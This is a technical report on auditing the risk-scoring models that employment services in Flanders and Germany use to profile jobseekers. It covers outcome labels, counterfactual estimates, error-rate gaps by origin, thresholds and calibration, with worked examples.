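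In Flanders, people counted as employed if they had worked through a temporary employment agency on at least ten of the previous 28 days. Trainees on a placement with an employer also counted, because most of them got a contract afterwards. The label was based on employment status on a single day, so someone who had worked for five months and lost the job on day 214 was labelled a failure, while someone who lost a job on day 216 was labelled a success. Groups that depend on agency work will therefore look closer to secure employment than they are.

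### Spells that outlast the data

The German records end in December 2017. If someone became unemployed in July 2017 and found work in October, their spell is complete. If they were still unemployed in December, their spell is right-censored, meaning the data don't show whether it went on to reach twelve months. Keeping only the completed spells that began in 2017 would have left only short ones, so Bach and colleagues dropped all spells that began after 2016.

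Careless handling of recent spells can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that 30 per cent of every group becomes long-term unemployed, but that half of one group's spells began in the final year of the data. Labelling all of those recent spells "not long-term" would make the group's base rate appear to be 15 per cent. This could easily happen to a group of recent immigrants.

Waiting for complete outcomes makes the training data older. A twelve-month label excludes anyone who registered in the past year, and a 24-month label excludes anyone who registered in the past two years, during which the labour market may have changed. The Flemish label requires only seven months. Survival models avoid this wait because they estimate the chance of leaving unemployment at each point in time and can use data from unfinished spells up to the last observation. But they still have to treat leaving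 for a job and leaving for other reasons as separate events.

### A fair model that looks unfair

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 300 are actually jobless after a year and 700 have found work. In both groups, the model flags 60 per cent of the jobless (180 people) and 20 per cent of the rest (140 people). Suppose also that a third of the jobless people in group B leave the register, so the data show these 100 people as successes. If leaving is unrelated to being flagged, the model had flagged 60 of them.

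| | Group A | Group B, as recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term unemployed | 300 | 200 |
| of whom flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Found work in time | 700 | 800 |
| of whom flagged | 140 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 56% | 38% |

An auditor would report that the model wrongly flags people in group B more often, but 60 of the 200 flags counted as wrong are correct. The gap in precision is larger than the gap in false positive rates. The statistical parity difference is correctly zero, because it compares the shares flagged without using outcomes, and the model flags 32 per cent of each group.

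A more accurate model would look less fair in this audit. If it flagged only 5 per cent of the people who found work, the recorded false positive rate would be 5 per cent in group A and 12 per cent in group B, where the same 60 mislabelled people would make up most of the apparent errors.

The example also assumes that flagged and unflagged people are equally likely to leave, which may not hold if, for instance, people leave to avoid a compulsory course. With the same model, group B's recorded false positive and false negative rates would be 30 and 60 per cent if all 100 leavers had been flagged, and 17.5 and 10 per cent if none had.

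Counting people who gave up looking as having found work can't explain every gap between groups. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, found that among Flemish jobseekers who found a job, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been misclassified as high risk. The comparison excludes people who left the register without a job, so they can't have inflated the gap.

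Retraining the model on the flawed records makes the fault harder to see. In those records, the base rate in group B appears to be 20 per cent instead of 30. If the model's inputs distinguish the two groups, the new model will give members of group B lower scores and flag fewer of those who are jobless, but it will look well calibrated when tested against the same records.

### When past support hides risk

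Even a perfectly recorded outcome can mislead, because it depends partly on the help the employment service gave. Suppose 100 people with little education each have a 60 per cent risk of long-term unemployment, and a training course halves that risk. The service sends all of them on the course, and 30 become long-term unemployed. Another 100 people each have a 40 per cent risk and get no help, so 40 of them become long-term unemployed. A model trained on these records will rank the second group as higher risk. If the service then moves the course places to that group, the first group's risk returns to 60 per cent.

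An ordinary risk score estimates how likely someone is to become long-term unemployed if the service carries on as before. But to decide whom to help, the service needs to know what would happen to them without help. The same problem affects the audit, because if the model rightly flags someone and the service then helps them into work, they count as a false positive.

Support can also make people more likely to be labelled long-term unemployed. In Germany, time on a programme counts as unemployment, so anyone on a course that lasts more than a year becomes long-term unemployed by definition. An auditor therefore can't assume that past support always makes people look less at risk, even if it helps them find work later.

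### Predicting the outcome without support

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose a model that predicts what would happen to each person without support. In their notation, *Y* is the observed outcome (here, 1 for long-term unemployed), *T* is 1 if the person got support and 0 if not, and *X* stands for the recorded characteristics. Each person has two potential outcomes, *Y*⁰ without support and *Y*¹ with it, and the records show only one of them. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome of people with characteristics *X*, some of whom had help. The counterfactual model estimates E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], and researchers can build it by fitting a model only to people who had no support. This works under three assumptions:

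- One person's outcome doesn't depend on whether somebody else got support (consistency). This is doubtful in a labour market, where a jobseeker who has been on a course may take a vacancy that another would have filled.
- The recorded characteristics include everything that affected both the decision to give support and the outcome without it (exchangeability). No data can test this. Caseworkers may act on things they notice in a conversation, such as low motivation, although Bach and colleagues argue that detailed work histories capture some of this indirectly.
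- Everybody had some chance of getting no support (positivity). This fails where rules guarantee help. Around 2018, for example, the Flemish service had to make every jobseeker under 25 an offer within four months, so there may be few comparable young people who went without.

The auditor still has to measure the errors. Using observed outcomes brings back the original problem, and using only unsupported people gives a skewed sample, because caseworkers chose whom to support. Coston and colleagues instead calculate a value for every person:

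φ = *s*₀(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − π(*X*))] × (*Y* − *s*₀(*X*))

Here *s*₀(*X*) is the counterfactual model's score and π(*X*) is the estimated chance that a person with those characteristics gets support. For someone who had support, the second term is zero and φ is the score. For someone who had none, the formula adds the model's error, with more weight if few similar people went without support. Suppose an unsupported man had a score of 0.4 and a 50 per cent chance of support, and became long-term unemployed. His φ is 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6. A probability can't exceed 1, but the average of φ over many people estimates the share who would have become long-term unemployed without support.

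The counterfactual false positive rate is the sum of (1 − φ) over the people flagged, divided by the same sum over everyone. Statisticians call this approach doubly robust because the estimate is sound in large samples if either *s*₀ or π is right.

Coston and colleagues use a school example to show how help that changes outcomes can distort comparisons between groups. A model predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Only boys can attend the tutoring, and everyone who attends passes. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without help. The model flags exactly those 80 pupils, and 20 of the flagged boys get tutoring. The observed false positive rate is then 25 per cent for boys (20 of the 80 who pass) and zero for girls, although the model made no mistakes.

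The method was tested on simulated data, where both potential outcomes were known. Without treatment, 40 per cent of people would have had the bad outcome, but only 17 per cent had it in the "observed" records. The ordinary model seemed better than the counterfactual one when judged by those records, but it was worse when judged by the true outcomes without treatment. The doubly robust estimates came closest to this true result.

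They then used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which families to investigate. With about half of all calls leading to an investigation, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly 50 per cent of the cases in which the authorities later removed the child from home, compared with 27 per cent for the counterfactual model. Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so this test assumes that the authorities' later decisions are a reasonable guide to risk.

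The counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when compared with observed outcomes. Coston and colleagues attribute this to Black families being more likely to get an intervention that lowered their risk. The doubly robust estimates showed good calibration for both groups. Coston and colleagues also prove that equal results on observed outcomes imply equal results on the outcomes people would have had without support only under a balance condition that will rarely hold. A service that adjusts its model to equalise the observed rates can therefore make the underlying inequality worse.

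Fairness researchers also use "counterfactual" in another sense, for what the prediction would be if a person had a different sex or ethnic origin. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) distinguishes the two senses and questions whether the second is appropriate for assessing risk. If a woman's risk is high because employers discriminate against her, scoring her as though she had always been a man could lower her score and deny her support.

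Achterhold and colleagues judged the method of Coston and colleagues infeasible for AMAS. They argued that it would mean withholding support just to collect data, which would be unethical, that using only people whom caseworkers had left without support would introduce selection bias, and that they lacked the original model and its training data. The ethical objection is weak because Coston and colleagues used past cases and withheld no support. Selection bias is a real danger, but the method's weighting is designed to correct it and can do so if the records contain the information caseworkers acted on. An auditor does not need the original training data, because the method can evaluate scores from any model.

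Achterhold and colleagues couldn't account for support during the follow-up with the Vienna file, which covered only 678 people. They could check only the support people had received in the four years before the study. About 28 per cent of the young people had taken part in a programme in that time. When they left out these participants, the false positive rate (the share of people who found work but whom the model had not put in the group with good prospects) fell from 85 to 78 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 67 to 62 per cent. These changes are modest and may be due to chance. The check also can't show how help given after registration changed the outcomes.

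A national employment service is in a much better position to try the method. The German records, for example, cover hundreds of thousands of people and include the dates they took part in programmes.

### Checks on the label

The easiest check is to ask the employment service why each unemployment spell ended and count the reasons separately by sex, origin, age and disability. If exits without a job make up 5 per cent of recorded successes in every group, they are unlikely to change the comparison between groups much. If they make up 5 per cent in one group and 25 per cent in another, the auditor shouldn't publish a comparison of false positive rates until someone has corrected the outcomes.

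Linking the unemployment register to other registers can explain many of the exits recorded without a clear reason. Social insurance records show who has a job, and records of education, sickness benefit, death and emigration show what happened to many of the others. But a missing job record doesn't prove that someone is jobless. The German data leave out self-employed people and civil servants, so a jobseeker who opens a shop can look the same in the data as one who stopped looking for work.

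Some exits will remain unexplained. The auditor can calculate the error rates twice, counting these exits first as successes and then as long-term unemployment. In the worked example, group B's false positive rate would be 25 per cent on the first count and 20 per cent on the second, and the audit should report both rates.

An auditor can usefully repeat the whole comparison under several labels, leaving the scores and flags unchanged. Sensible choices are more than twelve months on the register, no job after twelve months, and total days worked over two years. Each needs the same length of follow-up for everyone. A gap between groups that appears under every label is more likely to come from the model, but if it appears under only one, the auditor should check that label first. Refitting the model to each label is a different test, because it changes who gets flagged.

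To check for the effect of support, the auditor needs the dates of every course, subsidy and placement between the score and the outcome. The auditor can then compare how often flagged people in each group got help, which shows where a false positive may be someone the service helped to avoid long-term unemployment. If the records are detailed enough, the auditor can also compute the doubly robust estimates.

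Published checks of this kind are scarce. Kern and colleagues varied the model, the training data and the threshold, but always used the twelve-month label, and Achterhold and colleagues used only the seven-month one. The Flemish developers scored jobseekers' chances of finding work within 90 days and within 180 days, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. Switching between these horizons would therefore hardly have changed the ranking of jobseekers. But both horizons used the same definition of work, so the result doesn't show how the ranking would change if students, agency workers or people who fell ill were classified differently. VDAB counts exits into work separately from other exits, but does not link them to risk scores.

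## Comparing error rates between groups

An auditor who trusts the outcome label can compare groups by simple counting, but should decide what to count before looking at the results. Anyone who tries twenty groups at ten thresholds and reports the widest gap can make almost any model look bad. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the groups and write down how the records define them. "Foreign origin" can refer to a person's own birthplace or nationality or to their parents', and each definition puts different people in the group.
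2. Choose the threshold. To audit a service's practice, use the service's own. To compare two ways of selecting people, set both to flag the same share of jobseekers, because a rule that flags more people will usually produce more false positives.
3. Fill in the four counts for each group separately, using people whose records the developers did not use to train the model. A random forest fits its training data so closely that testing it on the same people makes errors look too rare.
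4. Calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group, and compare them both as differences and as ratios. Rates of 30 and 20 per cent differ by 10 percentage points and have a ratio of 1.5.
5. Repeat the last two steps at every other threshold, since the service may move its own next year.

### Three ways to flag a third of jobseekers

Desiere and Struyven's Flemish audit is the best-known comparison of this kind. They obtained the scores and later job histories of about 288,800 people who registered with the Flemish employment service, VDAB, in 2016. The scores came from the January 2018 version of VDAB's random forest, which was gradually replacing a rule-based system.

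In a set of slides on the audit, *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, Struyven (2020) gives the outcome as at least 28 days of work within six months. The developers described a version from about the same time as predicting whether a person would be in work on one particular day. Some short jobs count under one definition but not the other, so anyone repeating the audit should first establish which one applies.

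The audit compared three ways of flagging 33.8 per cent of jobseekers. The first was a lottery, the second flagged everyone with little education, and the third flagged everyone whose chance of finding work was below 45 per cent according to the model.

| | Lottery | Low education | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34% | 23% | 15% |
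| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34% | 43% | 39% |
| Difference | 0 points | 20 points | 24 points |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 1.85 | 2.6 |

The lottery treats both groups alike but does not predict who will stay unemployed. The model is the most accurate method but has the largest gap between the groups. Among people who found work, it had flagged 39 per cent of those of foreign origin and 15 per cent of those of Belgian origin.

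The ratio of 2.6 became the audit's headline result, but it does not show that the model wrongly flags fewer people in both groups than the education rule does, which matters to a service choosing between them. The rate falls from 43 to 39 per cent for people of foreign origin and from 23 to 15 per cent for people of Belgian origin. The ratio rises because the rate falls further for people of Belgian origin. Jobseekers of foreign origin who are about to find work are still more likely to be wrongly flagged under the model than in a lottery.

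### The people the model missed

The comparison needs false negative rates as well as false positive rates. Struyven's slides also give accuracy by origin, from which the false negative rates can be calculated.

A lottery that flags about 34 per cent of everyone is right about 66 per cent of the people who find work and 34 per cent of those who don't. Its accuracy in a group is therefore about 0.66 − 0.32 × the group's base rate. The lottery was right about 51.5 per cent of people of Belgian origin and 45.8 per cent of people of foreign origin, so about 45 per cent of the first group and 63 per cent of the second must have stayed out of work. With these base rates, the model's accuracy and false positive rates determine the rest of each error table. Per 1,000 people in each group, the model's results are roughly these:

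| | Belgian origin | Foreign origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed out of work, flagged | 185 | 434 |
| Stayed out of work, not flagged | 265 | 196 |
| Found work, flagged | 81 | 144 |
| Found work, not flagged | 469 | 226 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 39% |
| False negative rate | 59% | 31% |

(The counts are approximate, partly because the printed accuracies don't quite fit together. The model's accuracy is 65.4 per cent for Belgian origin and 66.0 for foreign origin, yet also 66.0 for everyone. An overall figure should lie between those of the groups. Checking this takes a minute and can reveal a misprint or people whose origin is unknown.)

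The model missed 59 per cent of the people of Belgian origin who stayed out of work, against 31 per cent of those of foreign origin. Calculated the same way, the education rule's figures were 62 and 52 per cent. Compared with the education rule, the model therefore finds far more of the foreign-origin jobseekers who need help, but only slightly more of the Belgian-origin ones.

The model classifies about two-thirds of people in each group correctly, so comparing accuracy alone hides a difference in the kinds of errors it makes. Its errors in the Belgian-origin group are mostly missed cases of long-term unemployment, while over two-fifths of its errors in the foreign-origin group are wrong flags.

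### How the threshold changes the gap

A service can change these results by moving the cut-off, without changing the model. When Desiere and Struyven lowered the cut-off from a 45 to a 30 per cent chance of finding work, so that the model flagged only people with a risk above 70 per cent, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 4.2. At low cut-offs the model flags few people, most of them of foreign origin.

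The difference between the two groups' false positive rates depends on how many people the service flags. It is zero if the service flags nobody, because both rates are zero, and also if it flags everybody, because both are 100 per cent. In between, the difference rises and then falls as the service flags more people. The ratio of the two rates tends to be highest when the service flags very few people, and drops towards 1 as it flags more.

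The table shows the two shapes. It assumes that the scores of people who found work form a bell curve of the same width in each group. The distance between the curves is chosen to reproduce the Flemish rates of 15 and 39 per cent. The other rows are illustrative and do not come from the audit.

| False positive rate, Belgian origin | False positive rate, foreign origin | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
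| 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6.0 |
| 5% | 19% | 14 points | 3.8 |
| 15% | 39% | 24 points | 2.6 |
| 35% | 65% | 30 points | 1.9 |
| 65% | 87% | 22 points | 1.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.1 |

On these curves, a ratio of 4.2 corresponds to rates of about 3.4 and 14 per cent, a difference of only 11 points. Moving from there to the audit's main cut-off would lower the ratio but widen the difference, so it could look like progress or a setback depending on which measure is reported. More people in both groups would be wrongly flagged.

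Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether one counts errors or correct decisions. Among people who found work, 39 per cent of those of foreign origin were wrongly flagged, compared with 15 per cent of those of Belgian origin, a ratio of 2.6. The shares correctly not flagged were 61 and 85 per cent, a ratio of 1.4 in favour of those of Belgian origin. The difference is 24 percentage points either way. An auditor should therefore publish each group's rate and treat the ratio and the difference as summaries.

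Desiere and Struyven plotted accuracy against the ratio for every cut-off, so that officials could see how each choice would affect both. They call the result an accuracy-equity trade-off, and Struyven describes it as inherent to any form of profiling. Their own figures, however, suggest that the trade-off applies only above the cut-off of 45, where accuracy peaks at 66 per cent. Very low cut-offs give low accuracy and a high ratio, so raising the cut-off at first improves both accuracy and equity.

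Struyven also concludes that, with a suitable cut-off, the model could be more accurate than the education rule without a higher ratio, or equally accurate with a lower one. This advantage is real but comes from flagging more than a third of jobseekers. As the table shows, a service can lower the ratio to 1.9 by wrongly flagging many more people in both groups, which hardly helps those of foreign origin.

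### Taking origin out of the model

A common response to a gap like this is to exclude origin from the model's inputs. The Danish tool used it. Struyven lists the Flemish model's inputs as current and past unemployment, work experience, age, studies, languages, preferred jobs and regions, and activity on the jobseeker's personal web page. Origin is not on the list, but Struyven warns that sensitive information is embedded in large datasets anyway.

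The education rule uses only a person's education, not their origin. It still wrongly flags 43 per cent of the foreign-origin people who find work, compared with 23 per cent of the others who do, because the two groups differ in education.

Native language is an even closer stand-in for foreign origin. In an invented example, 1,000 jobseekers have a basic risk of 40 per cent. A native language other than Dutch adds 10 percentage points, and foreign origin adds another 10, perhaps because some employers discriminate. The table gives the scores from three versions of the model.

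| Origin and native language | People | Model with origin | Model without origin | Model with origin averaged out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgian, Dutch | 720 | 40% | 41% | 42% |
| Foreign, Dutch | 80 | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| Belgian, other | 40 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| Foreign, other | 160 | 60% | 58% | 52% |

With origin removed, the model can't distinguish the 160 people of foreign origin who speak another language from the 40 of Belgian origin who do, so it gives them all their average risk of 58 per cent. Speaking another language now adds 17 points to the predicted risk instead of 10, because the language effect includes most of the effect of origin. The gap between the average scores of the two origin groups shrinks from 16 points to 10.

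At the audit's threshold of 55 per cent, removing origin from the model makes no difference to the people of foreign origin it was meant to protect. The model flags the same 160 people, and still wrongly flags 62 per cent of the people of foreign origin who find work. It now also flags the 40 people of Belgian origin who speak another language. It also underestimates the risk of the 80 Dutch speakers of foreign origin, who would miss out on support if the threshold were 45 per cent.

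The last column shows a remedy from Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing anti-discrimination policies in statistical profiling models* (2011), which Desiere and Struyven cite. The developer fits the model with origin included, so that language gets only its own 10 points, and then scores everyone as if they had the average origin. This reduces the gap to 6 points. The remaining gap comes from language itself, which a service may regard as a legitimate reason for offering a language course. But the scores no longer match people's real risks, and in this example a service that fills its places from the top of the list still picks the same 200 people. With many inputs, the smaller weight on language would change the order.

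An auditor can test in two ways whether removing origin from the model's inputs is worthwhile. The first is to try to predict origin from the remaining inputs. If the predictions are accurate, removing origin will probably achieve little. The second, more direct test is to refit the model without origin and recalculate each group's error rates. Both tests require data on origin, so a service that deletes this data to avoid discrimination can no longer check for it.

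### Whom the errors harm

Whether the Flemish gap disadvantages people of foreign origin depends on what happens after someone is flagged. According to Struyven, it depends on whether the service supports jobseekers or monitors them, and on whether the score determines the decision or only informs a caseworker.

People who are wrongly flagged lose time if they have to take a course, but they lose nothing if they are offered coaching they can decline. In the second case, the person who would otherwise have had the coaching place loses out. The people with reason to complain are then those who needed coaching but were not flagged, and they were more often of Belgian origin.

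In Flanders, more contact with the employment service, VDAB, can bring both help and scrutiny. VIONA's *De impact van de versnelde inzet op digitalisering van bemiddeling bij VDAB* (2023), a study for the Flemish government, notes that VDAB also monitors people on unemployment benefit and some others, and can sanction them.

Whether the model does more harm to one group depends on how harmful each type of error is. The error tables show that for every 1,000 people who register, the model produces 63 more wrong flags in the foreign-origin group than in the Belgian-origin group, and 69 fewer misses. If a wrong flag is as harmful as a miss, the total harm per registered person is about the same in both groups. People of foreign origin come off worse overall only if a wrong flag is at least about 10 per cent more harmful than a miss. This calculation is crude because it treats all wrong flags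 as equally harmful, but it is useful because a service has to state which error it considers worse, and by how much, to apply it.

The two errors also differ in how easily someone can correct them. A caseworker who meets a wrongly flagged person may notice within minutes that they need no help, but a person the model missed doesn't meet a caseworker, at least for a while. VIONA reports that in Flanders, regional guidance started after 112 days of unemployment even for people whom the service had judged able to search on their own. A miss there delays help by some months, but the delay could be much longer in a service without such a rule.

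Reporting only false positive rates, or only false negative rates, assumes a view of whether a flag helps or harms people. Desiere and Struyven call a model fair if its false positive rate is equal across groups. But false negative rates matter more where a flag brings support that people want, and by that measure the same model favours people of foreign origin.

### When base rates differ

Many statisticians object to comparing error rates between groups. If more people in one group stay unemployed, more of that group will have high scores, including many who eventually find work. Error rates will then differ even if every score is accurate, so a gap does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

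Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues developed this idea in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which deals with decisions to detain or release defendants before trial. They showed that, for a given burden of detention, applying one risk threshold to everybody best serves public safety. Equalising false positive rates generally requires different thresholds for different groups, so two people with the same risk get different treatment.

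To see how strong the objection is, suppose a model correctly estimates everyone's risk of long-term unemployment, which is either 70 or 40 per cent, and flags the people at 70 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 70 per cent, flagged | 250 | 550 |
| Risk of 40 per cent, not flagged | 750 | 450 |
| Stay out of work | 475 | 565 |
| of whom not flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Find work | 525 | 435 |
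| of whom flagged | 75 | 165 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 63% | 32% |

The scores contain no error and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the ratio of the false positive rates is 2.7, and both pairs of rates closely resemble the Flemish ones. The Flemish error rates alone therefore don't show that the model misjudged people of foreign origin.

Equalising the false positive rates would also mean missing more people in group B who stay out of work. To bring group B's false positive rate down to 14 per cent, the service would have to flag about 207 of the group's members instead of 550. It would then flag 145 of those who stay out of work instead of 385, and group B's false negative rate would rise from 32 to 74 per cent. If a flag brings help, this change would be hard to defend as fair to group B, because fewer of its members would get that help.

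The objection does undermine one claim in Struyven's slides, that equal false positive rates are a standard independent of existing inequalities in the historical data. The claim holds for a perfect model, which flags nobody who finds work and so has a false positive rate of zero in every group. But the rates of any realistic model depend on how risk is distributed within each group, and existing inequalities affect that distribution.

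Unequal base rates make a gap in error rates likely, but its size depends on the inputs and the threshold, which the service chooses. The Flemish audit applied three rules to the same people, so the base rates stayed the same, yet the ratios between the groups' error rates were 1.0, 1.85 and 2.6. Better information about individuals can also bring both groups' error rates closer to zero.

The objection also does not show that the model is sound, because a faulty model that overstated the risk of many people in group B could produce much the same gap as the accurate model in the example. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to check whether a given score means the same risk in each group. The Flemish results show no obvious sign of such a fault, since about 75 per cent of the flagged people of foreign origin stayed out of work, against 70 per cent of those of Belgian origin.

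Rejection by employers may contribute to a group's base rate of long-term unemployment. That would be a good reason to offer the people affected more help, but not to impose more duties on them. The base rate may also result partly from how the outcome was labelled or from the support the group received in the past.

The objection may be right about what caused the gap, but the gap still matters. Whatever the cause, a person of foreign origin who was about to find work had a 39 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. Error rates describe the combined effect of a model and a threshold on people, so they are poor evidence of a defect in the model itself, and auditors who present them as such are easy to rebut.

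### What Flanders uses now

VDAB still uses an AI model to score jobseekers. Every day, the model estimates each person's chance of working at least 28 days within six months, according to VDAB's monthly report on jobseekers, *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026). Temporary agency work, part-time work and placements with an employer all count. The inputs listed in the report are similar to those of the audited version: age, work experience, current and past unemployment, preferred occupations and knowledge of languages.

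VDAB combines the estimate with counsellors' judgements to sort the 219,218 jobseekers without work by their "distance to the labour market". The distance is short for 17 per cent, who have a more than 50 per cent chance of finding work. It is medium for 26 per cent, just under half of whom are on a course or a preparatory programme, while the rest have a chance of 35 to 50 per cent. The distance is long for 58 per cent, who have a chance below 35 per cent, health or welfare problems to deal with first, or both.

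An auditor who compared these three groups with later outcomes would therefore be testing the model, the counsellors and some fixed rules together. For example, a person with a good score can be placed in the medium group just for starting a course. To test the model alone, the auditor would need its daily estimates.

The published error rates don't carry over to this system. If the 2018 model were still in use and the ratio fell steadily between the two cut-offs the audit reports, a cut-off of 35 per cent would give a ratio between 2.6 and 4.2. But VDAB may have retrained the model many times since, and its clients have changed since the audit, which covered people who registered during 2016. In August 2026, half of all jobseekers without work came from groups that VDAB calls formerly inactive, such as people on social assistance or sickness benefit and people who registered without claiming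 unemployment benefit. VDAB (2025) reported that the number of people in these groups had almost doubled in five years, rising by 87 per cent among people on social assistance and 134 per cent among people on sickness benefit. Part of the growth comes from compulsory registration, which since 2023 has covered social housing tenants, among others. A model can make quite different errors for these groups than for people who recently lost a job.

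It may now be worth comparing error rates by digital skills as well as by origin. VIONA describes how counsellors on VDAB's telephone line use a first call to decide whether a jobseeker is self-reliant. They consider the person's motivation and requests for help, and also whether the person uses the online tools, has published a CV and has saved vacancies. People judged self-reliant get a phone call every three months, and the others get a personal counsellor. The study cites an estimate that 54 per cent of Belgian jobseekers have weak digital skills.

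For *Changing the Activation of At-Risk Jobseekers*, Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025) interviewed people about a related VDAB tool, a dashboard that displays jobseekers' efforts to find work. They argue that it has turned counsellors' attention away from differences such as race and class and towards particular data points, and that digital illiteracy has become the main criterion for judging a person's chances. Interviews can't establish how often those judgements are wrong. Auditors could measure this by calculating error rates for people with weak digital skills, if the service recorded those skills separately from their activity on its website. Someone who looks for work through friends and shop windows leaves no record on the website, so they may look the same in the data as someone who isn't searching.

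VDAB's August report gives the size of each distance group but no error rates, either overall or by origin. VDAB already has the daily scores and records of who finds work, so it could repeat the 2020 comparison for its current model by linking both to data on origin.

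## Checking calibration within groups

A sound model and a faulty one can produce the same gap in error rates, so an auditor who wants to judge the scores themselves has to compare them with what happened to people. Calibration within groups requires the scores to match the real risks in every group. In symbols, let *S* be the score, *A* the group, and *Y* equal 1 for people who become long-term unemployed. The condition is then that

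P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*

for every score *s* and every group *a*.

Researchers also use a weaker condition, sufficiency, which requires only that the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Suppose 40 per cent of both the migrants and the natives with a score of 30 per cent become long-term unemployed. The score satisfies sufficiency but isn't calibrated. This error may be tolerable for a service that ranks people and works down the list, but a service with a cut-off of 35 per cent will leave out people whose real risk is above it.

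### How to run the check

1. Take people whose records the developers did not use for training, and check that the score and the recorded outcome refer to the same event and the same number of days.
2. Sort the scores into bins, for example ten bins of ten percentage points, with the same edges for every group.
3. For each group and bin, calculate the average score and the share of people who became long-term unemployed. Plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are right, and points above it mean that the model underestimates the risk.
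4. Merge bins that hold too few people, and merge them in every group alike. With 100 people, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. It takes about 400 people to get that down to 5.
5. Fit a calibration line for each group, using logistic regression.

The line relates the real risk *q* to the score *s*:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))

If the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1, the scores are right on average. With an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 1, the model underestimates everyone's risk, and people with a score of 30 per cent have a real risk of 39 per cent. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, the scores are too extreme. A score of 80 per cent then corresponds to a real risk of 73 per cent, and a score of 20 per cent to a real risk of 27 per cent. Slopes below 1 are common in models that fit their training data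 too closely. The auditor needs the plot as well as the line, because a straight line can miss an error that affects only the middle of the range.

The Flemish score illustrates the first steps. Desiere, Van Landeghem and Struyven (2018), in *Wat het beleid aanbiedt aan wie*, followed the 288,765 people who registered in 2016 and counted how many in each score band had found work by the seventh month. This report restates their figures as the risk of not being in work.

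| Predicted risk | Not in work in the seventh month |
| --- | --- |
| 0–10% | 11% |
| 10–20% | 18% |
| 20–30% | 26% |
| 30–40% | 36% |
| 40–50% | 46% |
| 50–60% | 57% |
| 60–70% | 67% |
| 70–80% | 78% |
| 80–90% | 87% |
| 90–100% | 93% |

The model is well calibrated for jobseekers as a whole, with nine of the ten results falling inside their band. A line through the middle eight bands, taking the centre of each band as its average score, has a slope of about 1.0 and an intercept of about 0.1, so the real risks are slightly higher than the predicted ones. Part of this difference is probably due to timing. The model predicts whether someone will be in work on day 215, but people in their seventh calendar month had registered only about 180 days earlier on average, so some still had a month to find a job.

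### Good ranking, wrong risks

Developers often judge a model by how well it ranks people, but a model can rank people well even when its scores are badly wrong. If a developer halved a set of accurate scores, the ranking would stay the same, but a person with a 60 per cent risk would have a score of 30 per cent. The measure that Kern and colleagues used in Germany, the chance that someone who becomes long-term unemployed scores higher than someone who does not, would not change either.

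This can result from a deliberate choice about the training data. When only 15 per cent of people become long-term unemployed, a developer may train the model on a sample in which half of them do, so that it has more cases to learn from. Unless the developer corrects the scores afterwards, someone with a real risk of 15 per cent will get a score of about 50, and someone with a real risk of 30 per cent will get a score of about 71.

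A score can also be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. In Flanders, about 45 per cent of jobseekers of Belgian origin and 63 per cent of those of foreign origin stayed out of work. A model that gave everybody their group's figure would be calibrated in both groups. With a cut-off of 55 per cent, it would flag everyone of foreign origin and nobody else, so the false positive rate would be 100 per cent for people of foreign origin and zero for those of Belgian origin. A milder version can arise by accident. If the records contain little about qualifications from abroad, the model will give a migrant engineer and a migrant without schooling similar scores, close to the average for migrants. Those scores may pass a calibration test even though they're unfair to the engineer.

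### Calibration by origin in Flanders

Published calibration figures by group are hard to find for unemployment scores because the main audits focus on error rates. The Flemish publications contain enough information to approximate these figures fairly closely.

According to the figures in Struyven's slides, the model's precision, the share of flagged people who stayed out of work, was about 70 per cent for people of Belgian origin and 75 per cent for people of foreign origin. Among those not flagged, about 36 and 46 per cent, respectively, stayed out of work. These figures do not test calibration, which requires comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes within each group.

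These figures are compatible with calibration but don't establish it, because each one is an average over everybody on one side of the threshold. If half of the flagged people of foreign origin had a predicted risk of 65 per cent, the other half had 85 per cent, and the predictions were right, 75 per cent of them would stay out of work. The same share would stay out of work if they all had a predicted risk of 65 per cent and the model underestimated their risk by 10 points. Similarly, the figure of 46 per cent among the unflagged could arise because the model underestimates their risk or because many of them scored just below the cut-off of 55.

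Desiere and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, between the average prediction for each group and what happened.

| | No migration background | Migration background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobseekers | 223,587 | 65,178 |
| Average predicted risk | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Not in work in the seventh month | 45.2% | 63.1% |
| Underestimate | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |

They warn that the two rows can't be compared exactly because their timing differs. But timing is unlikely to explain all 4.1 points. Between the seventh and the thirteenth month, the share in work rose by at most 9 points in any band of scores. At that pace, another 35 days would add less than 2 points. People probably found jobs somewhat faster at the start of that period, so the true increase may be a little higher.

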